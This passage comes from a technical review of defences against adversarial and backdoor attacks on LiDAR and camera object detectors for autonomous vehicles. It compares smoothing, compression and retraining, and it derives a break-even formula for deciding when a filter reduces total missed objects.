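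Adversarial training produced much larger gains, but some are suspiciously large. The retrained SECOND detector scored 85.0% under attack and only 65.6% on ordinary scans, although an attack should make detection worse. The attack uses the true boxes to decide where to move points, so the network may have learned to infer the objects' positions from how the points were moved.

### Damage that needs no optimisation

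Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, asked how six detectors cope with cruder changes. Their program altered a quarter or half of the points on each detected object, in five levels:

1. Shift random points slightly in random directions.
2. Move random points towards the object's centre.
3. Move the outermost points towards the centre.
4. Add or delete points at random.
5. Add or delete points at the object's outer edge.

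Small random shifts made no significant difference. With half the points altered, level 2 cut mAP to about 75% of its normal value, and level 5 cut it to less than half. Pedestrian detection declined most, which the researchers attribute to pedestrians having the fewest points.

They discuss filters as countermeasures but did not test them. They expect random sampling and outlier removal to help mainly against added points. When points have moved towards the centre, the outline is already damaged, and removing points could make it worse. They also warn that a filter can itself act as a perturbation, for instance when outlier removal wrongly discards real returns.

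Their measurements give some support to that warning. At random locations, adding points did more harm than deleting them, but at the edge of an object, deletion usually did more. An overly strict outlier filter deletes those edge points, which may be why outlier removal scored lowest in the deleted-points test by Zhang, Hou and Yuan.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also suggest thinning out the points in the top corners of an object's bounding box, which are normally empty. They acknowledge that this requires knowing where the box is. The detector does not supply a box for an object that an attack has hidden.

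### Objects on car roofs

The rooftop attack by Tu and colleagues is a more realistic test for a filter. Besides the deformed ball, they altered models of objects people ordinarily carry on cars, such as canoes and bikes, and limited how far each vertex could move. A separate network trained to recognise such objects still identified the altered versions correctly. There is no obvious reason why an outlier filter would treat the points from a canoe on a roof as errors.

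In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the ball attack on five detectors and tried to improve the attack. They also placed an unoptimised ball on the roof. The table shows the share of 3D-box AP that each object removed on KITTI.

| Detector | Plain ball | Original attack | Best improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
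| PointPillar | 26.29% | 36.25% | 44.26% |
| PointRCNN | 15.34% | 22.35% | 37.30% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50% | 6.99% | 31.98% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 11.16% | 21.47% | 29.83% |
| SECOND | 9.62% | 12.66% | 17.45% |

These figures are much lower than the 80% that Tu and colleagues reported, but they measure lost AP on different detectors, whereas the 80% is the share of cars hidden.

Smoothing could offer only limited protection, because even a plain ball impairs detection. A filter that removed every optimised bump and left a perfect ball would reduce PointPillar's loss only from 44% to 26%. On PV-RCNN, turning the original adversarial object back into a ball would make detection worse. When Cheng and colleagues moved the objects to scenes from the CARLA simulator, the plain ball did about as much damage as the best optimised object on three of the five detectors.

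They also ran PointPillar in four simulated driving scenarios, with and without Gaussian noise added to the scan. The noise represented poor sensor conditions, but adding it is the same operation as the noise filter. Averaged over the scenarios, mAP for ordinary cars rose from 0.59 without noise to 0.66 with it, while mAP for cars with one of the improved objects on the roof fell from 0.34 to 0.21. The object therefore removed about 41% of the score on clean scans and 68% on noisy ones. The plain ball removed 14% on clean scans and 45% on noisy ones.

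The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. If the unit is metres, that is 20 times the setting in the filter study, so weaker noise might do less harm. Oddly, the noise improved detection of ordinary cars. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that noise will break up a solid adversarial shape.

Retraining worked better than filtering. Tu and colleagues retrained their detector with random objects on car roofs and, separately, with adversarial ones, and attacks then succeeded 5–20% of the time. A detector trained on many cars carrying objects is less likely to miss such a car.

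### Removing the object's points

*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between a filter and a purpose-built defence. Its smoothing baseline is a method that Zhu and colleagues proposed against their own cardboard ornaments. According to the paper, smoothing is effective against those ornaments, so their broad, flat faces may protect them from it less than one would expect. The paper adds that smoothing may make detection of ordinary objects less precise.

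The comparison used two attacks that rely on common objects. AdvLoc hides a car by placing objects such as cardboard or drone-carried billboards at carefully chosen spots around it. BALiDAR is a backdoor attack whose trigger is a ball on the car's roof. The comparison included only frames in which the attack had worked.

| Defence | Cars recovered, AdvLoc | Cars recovered, BALiDAR | Time per frame |
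|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.28–0.29 s |
| Shadow detection | 83.3% | 83.3% | 17–18 s |
| New defence | 93.3% | 91.7% | about 0.06 s |

Shadow detection looks for the empty region behind an object in a scan. It works well but is far too slow for driving. Smoothing fails against a flat sheet of cardboard because the sheet has no irregular surface to smooth. The comparison doesn't show that smoothing is useless in general, because it leaves out specially shaped objects, against which smoothing is most likely to work.

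The new defence is the LiDAR counterpart of local smoothing, but it looks for the hidden car instead of the adversarial object:

1. Remove the road surface and group the remaining points ahead into clusters.
2. If a cluster resembles a vehicle but the detector has reported none there, treat it as suspicious.
3. Use a neural network to estimate the surface of the vehicle inside the cluster, with 128 points if the cluster is sparse and 512 if it is dense.
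4. Measure the squared distance from each point in the cluster to the nearest estimated surface point, and delete the point if the result exceeds 0.08.
5. Run the detector again on the cleaned scan.

If the coordinates are in metres, step 4 deletes points more than about 28 cm from the estimated surface. The approach makes sense because cars vary much less in shape than the objects an attacker might use. It does not change the scan when the detector has already found the vehicle, so it should have little effect on ordinary detection.

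The network recovered 88–95% of hidden cars across four attacks and distances of 10 to 50 metres. Two of the attacks used specially shaped rooftop objects. The network still recovered 87–92% when trained on two attacks and tested on the other two, and 72–90% when trained on random clusters of points instead of real attacks.

In simulated street scenes, the defence made the system report a vehicle that wasn't there in at most 2.1% of frames. Bus shelters caused the most errors. On a small onboard computer, the whole process took 0.09 to 0.12 seconds per frame, close to the 0.1 seconds per sweep of a scanner running at ten sweeps a second.

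Tests with a real LiDAR and a parked sedan gave similar results, at 87–93%, but used only 30 frames for each combination of scene and attack. The rate for a van was 80%. When another vehicle was passing, the defence recovered 90% of hidden cars, but the reported time rose to 0.442 seconds, which may be a misprint, since the other road tests took about 0.05 seconds.

An earlier defence from the same group was much slower. *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a search program to place three boxes in the suspicious cluster, delete the points inside them and check whether a car appeared. The reward increased with the confidence of the detection and decreased with the amount of space deleted. The program recovered 81–97% of hidden cars at 40 to 65 metres but took 2.6 to 5.1 seconds per frame. A car at 50 km/h travels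 36 to 71 metres in that time.

The 2024 study has no smoothing baseline. Placing the boxes at random recovered 29–36% of hidden cars, and retraining the detector on 100 attacked scans per attack recovered about 10%. Retraining worked far better for Tu and colleagues, but the attacks were different and 100 scans is a small training set.

Neither study tested an attacker who had optimised against the defence. Such an attacker might keep the objects within 28 cm of the car's surface, or choose an unusual vehicle that the network reconstructs badly. The high recovery rates were therefore measured only against non-adaptive attacks, like the results for rotation on PointPillar before the attacker took rotation into account.

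The 2025 defence also works only if there is a vehicle to recover. An adversarial traffic cone has no ordinary car underneath it, and its points don't form a car-shaped cluster, so the defence would probably never start. For objects that are adversarial as a whole, the main evidence on filtering is still the median smoothing test by Cao and colleagues in 2021, which did not isolate the effect of filtering the LiDAR points.

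## How much ordinary detection is lost as input quality falls

A filter in front of a detector processes every frame, but very few frames contain an adversarial object, so even a small loss of ordinary detection can outweigh a large gain against attacks. Cao and colleagues checked for this loss only with a nearby cone. Tests on ordinary photographs give a much better estimate of it, at least for cameras.

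### JPEG compression

*First Gradually, Then Suddenly* (Gandor and Nalepa, 2022) gives the most detailed curve of AP against JPEG quality. Gandor and Nalepa ran nine detectors, all versions of Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet, on 5,000 COCO photographs at every JPEG quality from 100 down to 1. AP stayed level down to quality 96, fell roughly linearly to quality 40, and then fell increasingly fast, most steeply near quality 15.

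The table averages their results over the nine detectors. Small objects have an area below 32 × 32 pixels, and large ones have an area above 96 × 96 pixels.

| Score | Original images | Quality 25 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, all objects | 36.6% | 27.9% | 24% |
| AP, large objects | 50.1% | 40.6% | 19% |
| AP, medium objects | 40.5% | 30.9% | 24% |
| AP, small objects | 18.5% | 11.4% | 38% |
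| Recall | 62.6% | 51.6% | 18% |
| Precision | 66.4% | 65.1% | 2% |

Recall drops by 11 points while precision hardly changes, so compression mainly makes the detectors miss objects rather than report false ones. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) also attributes roughly half of the detection errors at quality 10 to missed objects. Missed objects are usually the more dangerous error for a vehicle.

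Compression reduces detection accuracy most for small objects, probably because they span only a few of JPEG's 8-by-8 pixel blocks and depend on the fine detail that compression removes. In *Lost in Compression* (2022), which used infrared images at quality 5, mAP fell by about 35% for small objects and 19% for medium ones, but barely changed for large ones.

The traffic cone in the KITTI images counts as a medium object at 7 metres but as a small one beyond about 16 metres, because it takes up less of the image. The cone test therefore provides little evidence about filtering at the distances where it does the most damage.

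Light compression reduces detection accuracy slightly. On drone images, compression at quality 90 lowered mAP by about 2.7% and at quality 70 by about 5.3%, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (2022).

Newer detectors give mixed results. In *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image*, Wu (2025) tested models that detect whatever objects a text prompt names. The table gives mAP on COCO for three of them. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of a square window around it.

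| Treatment | Grounding DINO | Detic | OWLv2 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 22.8% | 34.3% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 30.4% | 22.0% | 36.3% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 27.6% | 20.3% | 36.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 23.5% | 16.7% | 34.8% |
| JPEG, quality 0 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Blur, 4-pixel window | 28.7% | 19.8% | 35.2% |
| Blur, 8-pixel window | 21.4% | 14.2% | 31.0% |
| Blur, 12-pixel window | 15.1% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

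OWLv2 oddly scores lower on the original images than after light compression, so its results on degraded images are best compared with each other. Its score falls by only 4% between qualities 80 and 20. Grounding DINO and Detic lose about a quarter of their original scores at quality 20, which is similar to the older detectors' loss at quality 25.

In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) report a far smaller loss. They tested five sizes of YOLO12 on COCO and found that JPEG compression at qualities between 20 and 45 typically lowered mAP by less than 2%. This result is hard to reconcile with the other curves, and they give no detailed figures for JPEG.

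Their results on a mixed image set, in which half the images had one of six degradations chosen at random, allow a rough check of the small JPEG loss. If JPEG and the two other mild degradations each lower the smallest model's mAP by 1%, the average loss over all six is about 17%, so the loss on the mixed set should be about 8%. The measured loss was 7.8%. If JPEG had lowered mAP by 24%, the expected loss would be about 10%. The small JPEG loss therefore seems to be real for these models, although mAP scores don't combine exactly in this way. In practice, the loss has to be measured on the detector the vehicle will use.

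Lowering an image's resolution is usually a worse way to discard detail than compressing it. *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality and Distance of Objects* (2022) reports no loss of accuracy until compression had halved the size of the image files. Above a certain file size, compressing a high-resolution image also worked better than using a low-resolution one with little or no compression.

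### Blur and added noise

Blur reduces detection accuracy more at the strengths that defences use. In Wu's tests, averaging over an 8-pixel window reduced Grounding DINO's mAP by 32% and Detic's by 38%. Karimov and colleagues found a loss of 12–13% for Gaussian blur with windows of 7 to 11 pixels. Part of the difference arises because Gaussian blur gives the central pixels more weight, so it is milder than plain averaging over a window of the same size.

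Median smoothing may do less harm than either operation to a nearby car but more to thin objects. Still, averaging over 12 pixels halves Grounding DINO's score, which suggests that the widest median windows in the cone and dirty-road tests, 35 and 20 pixels, are unusable for general detection. The exact limit depends on image resolution, since the same window covers a larger share of a smaller image.

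Adding noise, which Meng and Chen proposed as a simple filter, also reduces detection accuracy. Karimov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 30 brightness levels out of 255 reduced mAP by 11–25%, and noise of 35 to 55 levels reduced it by 27–59%. The largest model lost the least. Vehicles often run compact versions of a network that store its numbers in 8 bits. Storing the smallest model this way increased its loss under the weaker noise from 24.5% to 29.4% but made almost no difference under blur.

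*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) applied 15 degradations, including blur, noise, JPEG compression and simulated weather, to three datasets at five strengths. The degraded version of COCO is called COCO-C. Averaged over all the degradations, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 36.3% to 18.2% on COCO and from 36.4% to 12.2% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. Losses in a driving system would probably be closer to those on Cityscapes.

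More recent detectors also lose accuracy on degraded images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), mAP falls steadily for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR as degradation gets stronger. On surveillance images in *OD-VIRAT* (2025), the strongest noise, motion blur or snow cut Deformable-DETR's score to about a third.

The loss also depends on the scene. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compares models trained on COCO with models trained on a simpler set of tool images. Blur affected the models trained on tools less, because the tools kept their overall shape and colour. A filter that is harmless in a tidy test scene may reduce detection much more in a busy street.

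Benchmark "severity levels" are a poor way to specify a filter. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, to compare two published versions of Gaussian blur. Level 3 in one version scored 0.161, about the same as level 1 in the other (0.171). Window sizes and JPEG qualities are easier to compare, though the image resolution has to be reported with them.

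How much the pixels change doesn't predict how much detection is lost. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog alters the whole image but leaves local structure intact, while noise in a few scattered pixels can be much more harmful. Running the detector is the only way to measure the loss at a given setting.

### Thinning and rounding LiDAR scans

There is much less evidence on LiDAR. The defence studies mostly report how filtered detectors perform under attack, not how ordinary detection falls as the scan loses points or precision. Becker and colleagues list three benchmarks of degraded data for 3D detectors (KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C) that would be a natural starting point for measuring this.

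A person at 50 metres returns about 14 points, and Apollo requires at least four points per cluster. If a filter keeps each point with a probability of one half, that person is left with fewer than four points about 3% of the time. If it keeps a quarter of the points, this happens 52% of the time, while a person at 10 metres still has almost 90 points. Real losses would begin sooner than this rough geometric estimate suggests, because a few points above the minimum don't guarantee a confident detection.

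Lossy compression of a scan often rounds the coordinates. Over a range of 100 metres, 8 bits give positions 39 cm apart, which would badly distort a pedestrian. With 12 bits, the positions are 2.4 cm apart, which is close to the size of the shifts in the adversarial cone and would probably leave ordinary objects nearly intact. A useful test would therefore concentrate on settings between 8 and 12 bits, which the cone test did not cover.

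### Retraining on degraded images

Retraining can recover much of the loss from compression. Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020), in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, found that a detector's mAP fell by 22.5% at JPEG quality 15 and by 73.4% at quality 5. After they retrained it on compressed images, the loss at quality 10 was 10.8%.

They also retrained a network that locates people's joints in photographs. Its score at quality 15 rose from 0.413 to 0.654, and its score at quality 95 stayed at 0.711. At least for that task, learning to handle compressed images did not make the network worse on high-quality ones.

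Fine-tuning doesn't always help this much. *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality and Distance of Objects* reports that it added only about 0.01 to mAP, possibly because the compression was milder and left little accuracy to recover.

Michaelis and colleagues tried a more general approach that did not use the test degradations in training. They trained the detector on both the original images and copies repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that it would rely less on texture. On Cityscapes, average AP under degradation rose from 12.2% to 17.2%, with almost no loss on clean images. On COCO it rose only from 18.2% to 20.4%, and clean AP fell from 36.3% to 34.6%.

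Retraining the detector cannot restore a distant post that a median filter has erased. Testers also have to measure the attack success rate again after retraining, because the attacker will optimise against the retrained detector.

### One sweep that measured both sides

A useful test reports attack success and ordinary detection at the same settings. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports both for JPEG compression, though it studies backdoor attacks. The attacker controls the detector's training and teaches it to miss or mislabel any object that carries a chosen trigger, in this case a small blue square.

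In tests of a range of JPEG quality levels on two detectors, FCOS and DINO, no level substantially reduced attack success without a significant loss of mAP. Quality 25 was the best compromise for attacks that change an object's label. At that level, the detector still reported the attacker's label for more than 60% of the objects with a trigger, and it found the correct label for less than 45%.

As with other backdoors, we can infer little about adversarial objects from the attack results. The loss of ordinary detection is more relevant, because a JPEG filter processes ordinary images the same way whatever the attack.

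Dunnett and colleagues also give a good reason not to choose a setting by mAP alone. An earlier backdoor attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on images with triggers to 3.75%, but made only 44% of the objects disappear. Assessing collision risk therefore requires counting missed objects directly.

### Choosing a setting

Suppose a detector with a heavy filter finds 60% of ordinary objects, and the raw ASR is 70%. The detector therefore finds 30% of adversarial objects, so the corrected ASR is (60 − 30) ÷ 60 = 50%.

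By comparison, a mild filter with a benign detection rate of 99% and a raw ASR of 66% has a corrected ASR of (99 − 34) ÷ 99, or about 66%. The heavy filter has a lower corrected ASR, but it misses more adversarial objects and far more ordinary ones. Corrected ASR is therefore the wrong quantity to minimise when choosing a setting, because the total number of misses is what matters on the road.

That total depends on how common adversarial objects are. Let p be their share of all the objects a vehicle encounters, m the added benign miss rate (the share of ordinary objects missed because of the filter), and ASR the raw rate with the filter on. Assume that the undefended attack always succeeds, that the unfiltered detector misses no ordinary objects, and that every miss costs the same. The expected misses per encounter are then:

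- without the filter: p
- with the filter: p · ASR + (1 − p) · m

The filter reduces the total when (1 − p) · m is less than p · (1 − ASR), which rearranges to:

p > m ÷ (m + 1 − ASR)

| Added benign misses, m | ASR with filter | Break-even share of adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 66% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 66% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 16.7% |
| 40% | 70% | 57.1% |

At the 66% ASR measured for median smoothing and an added miss rate of 1%, at least one cone in 35 would have to be adversarial before the filter did more good than harm. Adversarial cones are presumably far rarer than that in ordinary traffic. The case for the filter is much weaker if an informed attacker brings the ASR back up to 95%, as the fourth row shows.

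Cao and colleagues measured no added misses, which would put the break-even share at zero. But they used at most 100 scenes, and a filter that makes the detector miss an additional 3% of ordinary cones would still have about a 5% chance of causing no misses in 100 independent trials. Showing with 95% confidence that m is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 ordinary objects with no added misses.

Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If the unfiltered detector already misses some ordinary objects, those misses cancel out because they occur with or without the filter, and m still counts only the misses the filter adds. If the attack does not always succeed against the undefended detector, its success rate there replaces the 1 in the formula. For example, when m is 1%, an undefended success rate of 80% raises the break-even share from 2.9% to 6.7%.

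A designer can repeat the calculation for every kernel size or JPEG quality, using an ASR measured against an informed attacker. The designer can drop any setting that is worse than another on both m and ASR, like the heavy filter above. The best remaining setting is the one with the fewest expected misses at a plausible value of p, and it may well be to use no filter.

The break-even share also depends on how harmful each kind of miss is. If an ordinary miss is r times as harmful as an adversarial one, the share becomes r · m ÷ (r · m + 1 − ASR). An attacker can place a cone just after a blind bend, where missing it is unusually dangerous. If that makes an adversarial miss ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the share drops from 2.9% to 0.3%. If the ordinary objects lost to the filter are mostly pedestrians, and an ordinary miss is therefore ten times as harmful as an adversarial one,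 the share rises to 23%.

Some losses are delays rather than complete misses. If filtering means that an object has to appear twice as tall before the detector finds it, a vehicle that would have detected it at 60 metres now does so at 30. At 50 km/h, the vehicle loses about two seconds of warning. Such a delay may be harmless in a car park but fatal on a fast road, so using a single value of m for all speeds could be misleading.

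Running the filter only when something looks suspicious reduces the loss of ordinary detections. If a share h of adversarial objects and a share f of ordinary ones trigger the filter, the break-even share is f · m ÷ (f · m + h · (1 − ASR)). In its weaker result with brightness changes, VisionGuard flagged 80% of stickered signs and 19% of clean ones. With those rates, an m of 1% and an ASR of 66%, the break-even share is 0.7%, a quarter of the figure for an always-on filter.

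This calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the alarm is unrelated to how well the filter works, but a cluttered scene with small objects might both trigger the alarm and suffer most from smoothing. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't design the object to avoid the alarm, and the attacks on feature squeezing suggest that avoiding it may not be difficult.

A vehicle with enough computing power could instead run the detector on both the original and the filtered image and keep the boxes from both. The filter could then add detections without removing any, so m would be close to zero, but there would be more false alarms and twice the processing. The steady precision in Gandor and Nalepa's tests is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how many new false boxes the compressed copy would add.

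A second sensor can also make up for part of the loss. If LiDAR detects 90% of the ordinary objects that a filtered camera newly misses, an m of 1% for the camera becomes 0.1% for the vehicle, and the break-even share falls to 0.3%. The ASR must then count only objects that both sensors miss, as Cao and colleagues did. But LiDAR cannot tell whether a traffic light is red, and it returns very few points from distant pedestrians, who are also among the first objects the camera misses when its images are smoothed or compressed.
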